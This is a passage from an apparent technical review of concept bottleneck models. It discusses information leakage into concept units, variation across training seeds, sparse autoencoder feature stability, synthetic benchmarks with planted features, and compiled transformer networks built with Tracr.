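All of these methods target the concept units or what comes after them. Rounding an independently trained model's outputs doesn't change its hidden layers. The penalties do affect hidden layers, because training reduces them by changing the network's weights. But the layer below the concept units can still contain extra information even when their outputs are clean, because the last step can discard it.

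Galliamov and colleagues estimated how much information about the image was in the concept layer and in the hidden layer just below it, expecting their penalty to reduce both. Both fell clearly in a variant of the concept embedding model and, with more noise, in the autoregressive model. In the plain CBM, both layers held more information about the image with the penalty than without it. They attribute this to the unpenalised model compressing too much and losing useful features, while the penalised one keeps more information about the label. The plain CBM's impurity score still improved, so a better score for the concept units is not evidence of a cleaner hidden layer.

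## Differences between training runs with the same component labels

Two networks trained on the same component labels, with the same data and settings, can differ if they start from different seeds. An experimenter who trains only one reference network can't tell which of its properties come from the component labels and which from the seed.

Runs can differ in their predictions, in the information they contain, in the directions of a layer that carry it, and in how the concept units store any extra information. One test can't cover all of these. In the two-component example, suppose that four runs each produce a unit for $c_1$. The last column shows how often run A's label predictor, which answers "true" above 0.2, is right when it receives each unit's output:

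| Run | Neither true | Only $c_2$ true | $c_1$ true | Labels right with A's predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 100% |
| B | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 100% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 50% |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 75% |

All four units give the correct value of $c_1$ after rounding. D is clean, but A, B and C also reveal $c_2$ when $c_1$ is false. A and B encode $c_2$ in the same way, so A's predictor works on both, although their exact values still identify the run. C contains the same information as A and has the same leakage scores, but its two low values are swapped, so A's predictor does worse on C than on D.

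Hidden layers can differ more than this, because the next layer can undo a rotation or rescaling of the one before it.

### Using one run's concept units with another run's label predictor

The most direct evidence on stored extra information comes from *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, an informal study on the Alignment Forum. The experimenter trained CBMs on CUB with 109 attributes, using the original annotations of each photograph instead of the voted species labels. Every run started from the same copy of Inception-v3, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, but the small networks that predicted each attribute and the species started from new random weights each time.

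The three training methods gave very different accuracies:

| Training | Species right | Species right with all attributes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | about 70% | about 15% |
| Sequential | about 40% | about 30% |
| Independent | near 0% | 40–50% |

To reduce noise, the experimenter averaged the annotations used for the corrections over the training set. The joint models' 30-point lead before correction and their collapse afterwards suggest that their units held a lot of extra information about the species. The sequential figure is close to the 37.5% that Saralajew and colleagues reached from the true annotations alone. Independent models did so badly before correction because their label predictors overfitted the training annotations. Their poor result isn't evidence against their concept units, since independent and sequential training use the same component predictor.

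The two joint runs learned to store the same extra information in much the same way and at about the same speed. Each run's label predictor had worked on the other run's concept vectors throughout training, so the loss and accuracy barely changed when the experimenter started mixing the vectors partway through. The experimenter had expected each run to store the extra information in its own arbitrary way, which would have made it useless to a label predictor that received vectors from both runs. Training on the mixture might then have removed it.

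This agreement depended on the training settings. When only one of the two runs used dropout, accuracy across runs fell noticeably but stayed far above the sequential model's 40%. When the runs gave different weights $\lambda$ to the component loss, accuracy fell more the further apart the weights were. Models with $\lambda$ between 2 and 5 were fairly interchangeable, but the change between 0.5 and 1 may have been more abrupt.

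The sequential model's label predictor was more accurate on the joint models' vectors than on its own model's, although it had never trained on them. So at least some of the extra information must have been in a form that a predictor can use without learning a special code. Joint training may move each photograph's predicted attributes towards the typical profile of its species. A predictor that has learned those profiles would then identify the species more accurately. This would also help explain why separate runs agree, because the profiles are the same in every run.

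The agreement disappeared when the experimenter trained all of Inception-v3 from new random weights. This suggests that the shared pretrained network caused much of it. However, the test was basic, and the networks trained from scratch had far lower validation accuracy than the pretrained ones. Poorly trained networks may fail to share a code simply because they have learned fewer reliable features.

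Even the pretrained runs were not identical. The experimenter trained a small two-layer network to identify which of two runs had produced a concept vector, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Settings of the two runs | Source identified, without dropout | Source identified, with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Both with $\lambda=1$ | 82.3% | 98.1% |
| $\lambda=0.5$ and $\lambda=2$ | 86.0% | 97.9% |

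The two results are compatible, as runs A and B in the example show. A label predictor needs only the differences between species to be similar in both runs, whereas the source detector can use any difference between the runs. Because the runs can be told apart, a flexible label predictor trained on mixed vectors can learn a separate rule for each run, which limits the value of mixing. The experimenter trained on mixed vectors from pairs of runs, including pairs with very different $\lambda$, and found the same trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy after correction as with single models.

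The extra information was mainly in the units for attributes whose labels rarely vary. The joint models' predictions tended to differ more from the sequential model's for attributes with low entropy, such as those that are almost always absent, although the strength of this relationship varied a lot between settings. A unit for a rare attribute carries little information about that attribute, which leaves more room for other information. Anyone checking a reference for leakage should therefore look at the rare attributes separately, since an average over all units could hide leakage in them.

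All of this comes from one informal study of one dataset and one architecture, published as work in progress. The study looked at extra information that joint training rewards. It did not test whether runs trained only on components agree in the same way about the smaller amount of extra information left in their units.

### Equally accurate models that rely on different components

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare training runs more systematically in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*. A Rashomon set is a set of models that are about equally accurate but may work differently. Feng, Zhang and colleagues trained ten joint CBMs from different seeds on each of several datasets, all starting from the same pretrained vision transformer. They also trained ten models together with a penalty for producing similar concept vectors.

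For each model, they used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to find the ten components with the most influence on the label. They then counted how many different components appeared in at least one model's top ten:

| Dataset | Ordinary seeds | Models trained to differ |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 51 | 63 |
| AwA2 | 43 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36 | 61 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 36 | 57 |

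If every model had relied on the same ten components, the count would be 10. The ordinary runs therefore agreed poorly about which components matter, even though all the models compared were within about 1.5 percentage points of the best one in component and label accuracy. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment, two independently trained CBMs on CUB shared most of their largest weights, but their label predictors had learned from the same true attribute values.

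The concept vectors agreed more closely than the top-ten lists. Feng and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average between ordinary runs was 0.80 for two easily confused bird species and 0.85 for bobcats and leopards. The models trained to differ reached 0.61 for the birds and 0.16 for the cats.

The similarity can be as low as 0.16 with few wrong predictions because these models pass on unbounded scores. Suppose two components are both present, and one run scores them 10 and 1 while another scores them 1 and 10. Both runs correctly predict that the components are present, yet the cosine similarity is only 0.20. The labels determine the signs of the scores but only loosely constrain their sizes. Training with ordinary seeds produces only a small part of the variation the labels allow, so close agreement between ten runs doesn't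 show that the labels allow only one solution.

After rounding, the outputs of two runs trained on the same component labels can differ only where at least one run makes a mistake, so two perfectly accurate runs have identical outputs. Repeated runs therefore matter much less for a reference made of rounded component predictions than for one that uses raw scores or hidden layers.

### Convergent learning

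Researchers began comparing hidden layers across seeds in networks without component labels. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, from different initial weights. The four networks' accuracies on ImageNet were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. For each unit in one network, Li and colleagues looked for the most similar unit in the same layer of another. They found no match with a correlation above 0.5 for these shares of units:

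| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units without a match | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

In the first two layers, a weighted sum of a few units in one network (4.7 on average in the first layer and 2.5 in the second) predicted a unit in the other network fairly well, even for many units without a single counterpart. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some of the same low-dimensional subspaces but divide them among units differently. One network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five. The method worked poorly in the deeper layers, for reasons they didn't fully understand, so it can't show whether those layers share subspaces too.

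*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) compared subspaces and found that convolutional layers were less similar between networks trained from different initial weights than researchers had expected. It left open whether the networks had learned different things or whether matching subspaces is a poor measure of similarity. A year later, Kornblith and colleagues gave some support to the second possibility by showing that CKA could match corresponding layers where other measures failed.

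Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their initial weights and had accuracies between 84.4% and 85.9%. For each network, they computed how far apart its activations were for every pair of 1,000 test images. They then squared the correlation between two networks' distances to get the share of variance the networks have in common. This share was only 44% in the final layer. Changing the initial weights altered the representation about as much as training on different images of the same categories did.

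When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations within each category before comparing the networks, the shared variance in the final layer rose to 88%. The networks therefore arranged the categories similarly but differed in how they arranged the images within a category. Networks trained on the same component labels may differ in a similar way, since training rewards them for separating black wings from white ones but not for arranging the black-winged birds in any particular way.

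The 44% comes from distances based on correlation, while Euclidean distance gave 74%. Dropout raised the correlation-based figure to 65% at the best setting. In ten copies of AlexNet, the lowest shared variance in any layer was 62%. Mehrer and colleagues advise neuroscientists to treat networks like participants in an experiment and draw conclusions from groups of them.

Other tasks produce much closer agreement. *Visual perception of liquids* trained one architecture 100 times, changing the initial weights and the order of the data, and found very similar activity across runs, with CKA just below 1 in the first layer. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) found the same large-scale organisation across four seeds of a small language model, with differences in the details. These studies use different measures, so their results don't give a single figure for how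 much seeds matter.

Training on many components should reduce variation between runs, because a hidden layer has to support many predictions at once. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) provides some support for this. It compares networks trained on one task with networks trained on several, using three seeds for each combination. Networks trained on the same single task sometimes differed considerably. With two tasks, the lowest average CKA between seeds was 0.89 in the layer compared, and agreement increased further with the number of tasks.

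A reference trained on 112 bird attributes may therefore be more reproducible than one trained on two synthetic components. But the labels still leave many directions in a large hidden layer unconstrained, and similarity between runs does not show whether their shared solution is clean.

### Training history

Earlier training can also affect a network's hidden layers long after it has stopped affecting the network's accuracy. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of small convolutional networks on handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

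Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97% accurate and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this criterion within 10,000 training steps. At that point, the matched networks still gave different predictions for 3.06% of images, and their average CKA over two hidden layers was about 0.86.

Two networks can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. After 10,000 steps, the networks in all 20 pairs were wrong on about 1.5% of images on average, so the two networks in a pair could disagree on about 3% at most. They disagreed on 2.74%, which suggests that they mostly made different mistakes.

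More training on the same data did not make the hidden layers converge. Mutlu continued training five pairs to 50,000 steps, and their average CKA fell from 0.85 at 10,000 steps to 0.81. The decline is too uncertain to show that the networks kept moving apart. The result was similar when both early tasks used all ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other, so the effect doesn't depend on learning different digits first.

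The information in the hidden layers was nevertheless almost the same. Mutlu fitted linear probes to the frozen networks with different numbers of labelled images. With 25 images per digit, the average difference in probe accuracy between the two training orders was 1.0 percentage point, and with 500 it was 0.09 points. An experimenter using only well-trained probes would conclude that the networks were equivalent, while one using CKA would see a clear difference, because the two methods measure different properties.

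The paired networks in this study had the same initial weights and differed only in their early training, so the study doesn't test the effect of seeds. It also used only small networks and handwritten digits. But pretraining is an early phase of training too, so the result gives a reason to expect that fine-tuning on component labels will leave traces of whichever pretrained network the experimenter started from.

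### Features that recur across seeds

Changing the random seed can change which features researchers find, even in the same network. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct another network's activations from a few features at a time. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, and they differed only in their initial weights.

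Gerasimov and colleagues counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. In the main setting, 52% of features were stable and about 10% were unstable. The average feature recurred in about 75% of runs. Longer training doesn't remove the instability, since about 8% of features were still unstable with ten times as much training data.

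The proportions of stable and unstable features depend on the autoencoder's design. In the main type, which keeps a fixed number of features active at a time, raising that number from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%. An older type, which instead penalises total activity, had 81% stable features and less than 1% unstable ones at one setting, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

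Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features were rarer and that removing them had little effect on GPT-2's predictions. Although individual unstable features didn't recur, the subspaces they occupied largely did. To show how this can happen, the researchers generated artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs. Each autoencoder learned the plane but represented it with different directions, much as Li and colleagues had suggested for groups of units.

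Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation for why some features are more reproducible than others. They prove that if a language model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, then under certain conditions larger autoencoders recover more of these features, starting with the most common. In line with this theory, about 70% of the features recovered by autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

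Component labels avoid part of this instability because they assign each component to a particular unit, so the experimenter doesn't have to search for the wing-colour unit in every run. In the hidden layers, however, wing colour can occupy the same subspace in two runs but involve different units, so comparing those layers unit by unit would exaggerate the difference between runs.

A feature's recurrence across training runs is useful evidence that it reflects something learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that were stable across runs fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the features could still look convincing. But a feature can recur in every run and still mix two components, if the data or the pretrained network favour that mixture.

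### How many runs a reference needs

None of these studies derives a minimum number of runs for a reference, and the right number depends on the conclusion the experimenter wants to draw. Two runs give only one measurement of how similar references are, so they can't show how much that similarity varies. Five runs give ten pairs, and ten runs, as in Mehrer and colleagues' experiment, give 45, although pairs that share a network aren't independent.

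A simple ranking argument gives a more definite answer. Suppose that each network receives one score, such as how accurately a probe recovers $c_1$, and that label-only and component-trained networks really have the same distribution of scores. With $n$ references and one label-only network, the label-only network will have the lowest score by chance with probability

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The experimenter would need 19 references to bring this down to 5%. Training several label-only networks is more efficient. With $n$ references and $m$ label-only networks, the probability that every reference scores higher than every label-only network by chance is

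$$\frac{n!\,m!}{(n+m)!}$$

If the kind of training made no difference to scores, the chance that every component-trained network would outscore every label-only network would be 1 in 20 with three of each and 1 in 252 with five of each. Five of each is therefore a reasonable minimum for a claim about the two kinds of training. Ten of each would be safer for raw scores or deep hidden layers, where runs can vary widely and the two groups' scores may overlap. If the reference consists only of rounded outputs, three runs may be enough to check that they make few mistakes and similar numbers of them.

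These calculations assume independent runs, but runs that start from the same pretrained network are not independent. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) gives an idea of how much the starting point matters. It compares bird classifiers fine-tuned from networks pretrained on images with two different methods, DINO and MAE. Two classifiers that started from the same DINO network but used different fine-tuning seeds had an average similarity of about 0.89, compared with about 0.80 for classifiers that started from different pretraining methods.

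Pretraining seeds also matter. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) finds that pretraining runs differing only in seed develop markedly different representations early and keep them throughout training. As its title indicates, the paper links these differences to how well the networks generalise after fine-tuning. If an experimenter starts from an unfavourable pretrained network, every reference fine-tuned from it may have the same weakness.

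More runs from the same start can't average this away. Let $\sigma_P^2$ be the variance of a score between pretrained networks and $\sigma_R^2$ the variance between fine-tuning runs from the same one. With $b$ pretrained networks and $r$ runs from each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{b}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{br}$$

If $\sigma_P^2=4$ and $\sigma_R^2=1$, ten runs from one pretrained network give a variance of 4.1, while two runs from each of five pretrained networks give 0.9. An experimenter with ten runs should therefore spread them over several pretrained networks. If only one pretrained network is available, the results apply to references built on that network, and the label-only networks should start from it too so that the starting point doesn't differ between the groups.

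Errors that all runs share are harder to deal with. Suppose five wing-colour predictors are each wrong on 10% of photographs. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be wrong on only 0.9%. If all five infer wing colour from the bird's head because their pretrained network represents heads especially well, they will tend to fail on the same photographs, and the vote will still be wrong on about 10%. Leakage was also shared in the bird experiment, where the pretrained runs agreed even about information that should not have been in their concept units.

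References built from different pretrained networks can still make the same mistakes, because they all learn from the same component labels. With CUB's voted labels, every run can score well on a wing attribute by recognising the species instead of looking at the wing. The experimenter can detect this error by changing the wing in the photograph, but not by training more networks on the same labels.

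## Synthetic tasks with planted features

Generating data with planted features can avoid CUB's species-level labels and recurring combinations of attributes. In the two-component example, an experimenter could sample $c_1$ and $c_2$ at random, show each as a square or a triangle in an image, and compute the label from the rule. The experimenter would then know the true value of both components for every image and the exact rule that connects them to the label.

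Planting features in the data doesn't reveal how a trained network represents them. A network trained on these images might store the two components separately or store only their sum, and the data are the same either way. It might also learn something the experimenter didn't think of as a feature. *CENDRe* (2026), which plants patterns in time series, also counts the absence of each pattern as a feature, because a model can learn a pattern's absence as readily as its presence. A network's representation is known in advance only if the features are written into its weights, as in compiled networks.

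### Images with known shapes, textures and colours

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen generated images of objects in every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Each image in a second set showed a large letter (the shape) made up of small copies of another letter (the texture). They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one feature, then froze the networks and fitted linear probes for all the features.

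They began with untrained networks. Probes on the last convolutional layer recovered colour perfectly, shape less well and texture least well. On the letter images, probes on AlexNet recovered both features more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Alain and Bengio had seen something similar with handwritten digits.

Training a network on one feature made that feature easier to recover and the others harder. The others could still be recovered at above-chance rates even though the features were independent, so the network's upper layers kept some information about features it wasn't trained on.

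They also trained networks on labels that two features predicted equally well. When shape and colour both determined the label, probes on AlexNet recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In two of the three layers tested, shape was harder to recover than in an untrained network. When the two features were shape and texture, shape was easier to recover. In both cases, the feature that was easier to recover before training was also easier to recover afterwards. A network trained only on labels can therefore represent a component poorly even when that component predicts the label perfectly.

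A related task joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, and either half alone determines the label. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 finding by Shah and colleagues that trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit. The 2026 paper treats the top-ranked parts of a spectral analysis as a network's most important features and finds that networks generally do respond to the photograph. Both findings can be true if networks represent the photograph without relying on it to predict the label.

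Hermann and Lampinen also compared whole networks using representational similarity analysis (RSA), as Mehrer and colleagues did. RSA correlates two networks' distances between images. The average correlation was 0.62 between two networks trained on shape, 0.41 between two trained on texture and 0.62 between two untrained networks. The baseline for judging a label-only network therefore depends on the component.

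### An easy feature and a hard one

To test difficulty more precisely, Hermann and Lampinen used inputs of 32 binary values. Half determined an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute. The other half determined a hard feature, the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs, which is true if exactly one of them is 1. XOR is the smallest case of parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses larger parities because theory gives a precise measure of how hard they are to learn.

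The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's agreement varied between 50% and 100% across experiments. When the easy feature agreed 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard feature, even though the hard feature matched the label more often. Probes recovered the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it for its predictions, and nonlinear probes did little better. A network trained only on labels can therefore lack a component that would have improved its predictions.

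These networks had only 256 training examples, which may have favoured the easy feature. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) treat learning as compression, so that a complex feature is worth learning only if it saves more bits in describing the labels than it takes to describe the feature. The hard feature, which is right 90% of the time, leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each label, and the easy one, which is right 80% of the time, leaves 0.72. The hard feature therefore saves about 65 bits over 256 examples and about 2,500 bits over 10,000, so with enough data it is worth learning even if its description is much longer. On a semi-synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple features to complex ones in the order that Kasetty and colleagues predicted.

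Hermann and Lampinen also trained a network to output both features, which makes it a component-trained network. Its representation closely resembled that of networks trained with a perfectly predictive easy feature. Networks that had to rely on the hard feature resembled each other much less, probably because there are several ways to compute XOR. The table shows the hidden units of two networks that both compute it perfectly from inputs $a$ and $b$:

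| Inputs that are 1 | Network A: "$a$ or $b$" | Network A: "$a$ and $b$" | Network B: "only $a$" | Network B: "only $b$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Network A subtracts its second unit from its first, and network B adds its two units. Network A gives the same activations for the two inputs where XOR is true, and network B gives the same activations for the two where XOR is false. Their CKA is only 0.20, and the correlation that RSA uses is negative. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that real networks are more similar than these two because a wide layer will contain some units of both kinds.

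### Difficulty, learning order and frequency

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann studied component-trained networks in more detail in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, the source of the earlier example with an odd-or-even sum. The networks predicted both features perfectly on new data. Yet the easy feature, the value of one input, accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one, based on the sum of four other inputs, accounted for only about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*).

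If a reference layer held only these two features, and the easy one had ten times the variance of the hard one, its CKA would be 0.995 with a layer that held only the easy feature and 0.10 with a layer that held only the hard one. A label-only network could therefore appear to match the reference almost perfectly while lacking the hard feature.

To test whether learning order caused the gap, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature first, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. They then also counted all the variance that any pattern of the hard feature's four inputs could explain, including intermediate steps in computing the feature. With both changes, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature came out slightly ahead. The bias therefore seems to come partly from learning order and partly from the number of ways a network can compute a hard feature.

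Features that were true for 10% of inputs also accounted for less variance than equally difficult features that were true for half of them. A reference trained on CUB may therefore represent the rare attributes weakly even if it predicts them well. In transformers, features that came earlier in the output sequence tended to account for more variance.

The hard feature was important despite its low variance. When Lampinen, Chan and Hermann shifted the hidden activations along the direction of one feature, the network's output for that feature flipped while its output for the other stayed the same. Flipping the output for the hard feature took a smaller shift than flipping the output for the other.

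The bias sometimes favours harder features. In ResNets trained to classify shape, texture and colour, shape accounted for the most variance, although it was the slowest to learn. When the images contained more objects and each feature had only two classes, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape. In the binary-input experiments, training with Adam and moderate dropout led to a slight bias towards the hard feature. Experimenters should therefore measure how much variance each component explains in their own reference instead of assuming that the easiest component dominates.

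### Robots and Sudoku boards

Skirzyński and colleagues built two generators specifically for testing CBMs. One draws fictional robots of two types, Glorps and Drents, from 7,680 combinations of body parts. The other draws completed Sudoku boards, some of which break the rules. An experimenter can control these properties:

| Property | Robots | Sudoku boards |
|---|---|---|
| Label rule | Any chosen probability of each type, given the body parts | Valid only if every row, column and block is correct |
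| Concept detail | Feet as pointy or flat, or as ten separate shapes | One component per row, column and block, so 27 on a standard board |
| Noise | Image resolution, random labels, vague text descriptions | Image resolution, handwriting, pencil marks, wrong labels |
| Missing component labels | Missing at random, or more often when the component is present | – |

The robot experiments used training images with only six of the ten foot shapes and test images with all ten. One CBM learned the components in the true rule, including whether the feet were pointy. Another learned a separate component for each of the six familiar foot shapes, as an annotator who had seen only the training images might have defined them. After the experimenters corrected every component, the first CBM was right on about 91% of robots with unfamiliar feet and the second on about 77%. Both were right on more than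 90% of robots with familiar feet. The second CBM did worse on unfamiliar feet because its components, which were based on the shapes in the training data, could not record that an unfamiliar foot was pointy.

Two more failures began with the data. In one, the images were so small that component predictors could detect knees no better than chance, and no training method can make a clean unit for something the input doesn't show. In the other, CLIP supplied the component labels, and correcting components to their true values lowered the CBM's accuracy by 14.7 points on average. Just rounding the CBM's component outputs lowered it by 11.3 points, so most of the loss came from removing extra information in the unrounded outputs, not from changing any component's value.

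Other failures depended on the architecture. In the concept embedding model, probes trained on robots with unfamiliar feet recovered the shape of those feet from the vectors with at least 99% accuracy. Probes trained on familiar feet had between 30% and 90% accuracy, depending on the seed. The vectors contained the information, but in a form that neither the probes trained on familiar feet nor the model's own label predictor could use well. An experimenter who fits probes only to familiar data could wrongly conclude that a network lacks a component.

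The probabilistic CBM replaces a corrected component with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". For knees, the two vectors were nearly identical, so corrections had little effect. In the energy-based CBM, removing the component terms from the loss raised label accuracy by about 8 points, because learning an incomplete set of components had made the shared image encoding less informative about the label.

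Small component errors add up on the Sudoku boards. At 50 pixels per cell, the CBM predicted 97.5% of components correctly, but a quarter of boards had at least one error. At 10 pixels, it predicted 92.3% correctly, and 59% of boards had an error. If errors were independent, about 50% and 88% of boards would have had one, so the errors must cluster on the same boards. Clustering makes sense because one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once.

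Skirzyński and colleagues also let the models decline to answer when they were uncertain, aiming for 99% accuracy on the boards they answered. At the higher resolution, the CBM answered 80% of boards and a label-only network answered 3%. The researchers suggest that the CBM had an easier task because it learned the components and the rule separately. But its component predictor received the digits already grouped into rows, columns and blocks, while the label-only network did not. Some of the advantage may come from that grouping, which also makes each concept unit local by design.

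### Planting features in activations

Experimenters can also skip the trained network and plant features directly in artificial activations. Each activation vector is a sum

$$x=\sum_i a_i f_i$$

of known directions $f_i$ with known amounts $a_i$, most of which are zero. The representation is then known exactly, which makes this a good test of methods for finding features, such as probes and sparse autoencoders.

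Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones. A planted feature counted as found if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it:

| Autoencoder | Found when all features are equally common | Found when frequencies vary widely |
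|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three weaker kinds of autoencoder still explained about two-thirds of the variance in the first setting and 71% in the second, so good reconstruction did not show that they had found the features. When the features varied in frequency, the autoencoders found almost only the most common ones. On activations from a real language model, autoencoders restricted to random directions or random activation patterns scored nearly as well on standard tests as fully trained ones, much as random projections did in post-hoc CBMs.

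*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features vary in frequency, correlate with each other and form hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. The autoencoders had room for 4,096 features. The best kind, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, which measures how well each learned feature detects when its best-matching planted feature is active. The score ignores planted features that match no learned feature, so it doesn't show what share of the planted features the autoencoder found.

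Linear probes trained on the true values of the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974. Component labels therefore make the task much easier, since they specify the features in advance. But the task also suits linear probes perfectly, because every planted feature is a linear direction.

Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their active features one at a time, had the best reconstruction but recovered the planted features poorly. As the planted directions overlapped more, the autoencoders' reconstruction improved but their feature recovery got worse.

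Researchers can also use planted features to test the scores they rely on when the true features are unknown. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked three scores from a widely used benchmark against known features. One score measures how well removing certain features corrects a biased classifier. It became negatively correlated with recovery of the known features when many features were removed. On a real language model, the same score fell as the autoencoders trained. A score based on probes for 113 datasets was the most reliable.

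### Whether planted results carry over to natural data

Skirzyński and colleagues expect a result from a task with planted features to hold on a real task if the same mechanism is at work in both. They tested this for the finding that corrections harm label-free CBMs, whose component labels come from CLIP. The harm also occurred on real data, though its size varied. In a single training run on 25 CUB species, using the original annotations of each photograph, correcting every component raised an ordinary CBM's accuracy from 40% to 71% and lowered a label-free CBM's from 85% to 45%. On photographs of skin lesions, corrections again helped the ordinary CBM, while the label-free CBM fell from 70% to about 60% after a few corrections but recovered to 69% after all seven.

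Studies of natural data also provide evidence that networks learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026) reviews several of them, but notes that networks may actually favor frequent patterns, and that simple patterns may just happen to be frequent in nature. Planted data can separate the two explanations. When Lampinen, Chan and Hermann varied difficulty and frequency independently, both affected how strongly the networks represented a feature.

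Other results don't even carry over from one planted task to another. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on the hierarchical features but were among the three kinds that failed on the unstructured ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that their benchmark reproduces several patterns known from real language models, including the gap between autoencoders and probes, but acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly those features correlate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly argues that applying a planted result to a trained network requires checking how the network's features are distributed and represented, both of which are unknown.

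Failures on synthetic tasks may carry over to real models better than successes do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an autoencoder that fails when every feature is a linear direction is unlikely to work on a real model. Their argument holds only if the synthetic task is no harder than the real one. In their benchmark, each direction has an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 to its closest neighbour. They estimate that packing a billion features into a small language model would produce similar crowding. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, as in the experiment of Korznikov and colleagues, the average is about 0.36. Some of the failures in that experiment may therefore occur because its features are more crowded than those in a real network.

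## Compiled networks with a known algorithm

A compiled network gets its weights from a written program instead of from training. The experimenter therefore knows both which components are present, as with features planted in data, and how the network computes with them. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compiler used in most of this research, which produces transformers, the architecture of current language models.

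### How a program becomes weights

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as letters or words. At each position it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to that list. Attention layers move information between positions, and feed-forward layers compute new values at each position separately.

Programs for Tracr are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to feed-forward and attention layers. An operation on each token separately becomes a feed-forward layer. An operation that selects positions and averages a value over them becomes an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer.

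One of Lindner and colleagues' example programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It sets a variable, `is_x`, to 1 wherever the token is "x" and to 0 elsewhere. For each position, it then selects that position and all earlier ones, and averages `is_x` over them to get the output, `frac_prevs`.

Tracr works out which values each variable can take and reserves separate directions for it in the residual stream. A numerical variable gets one direction, while a categorical variable, such as token identity, gets one for each category. Tracr then translates each operation separately, arranges the results in layers and assembles the weight matrices.

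The network for this program has 14 directions. Twelve hold the input, which consists of the token, its position and a constant, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. For the sequence "x a c x", the layers compute these values:

| Layer | Variable | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attention | none | – | – | – | – |
| First feed-forward | `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second attention | `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
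| Second feed-forward | none | – | – | – | – |

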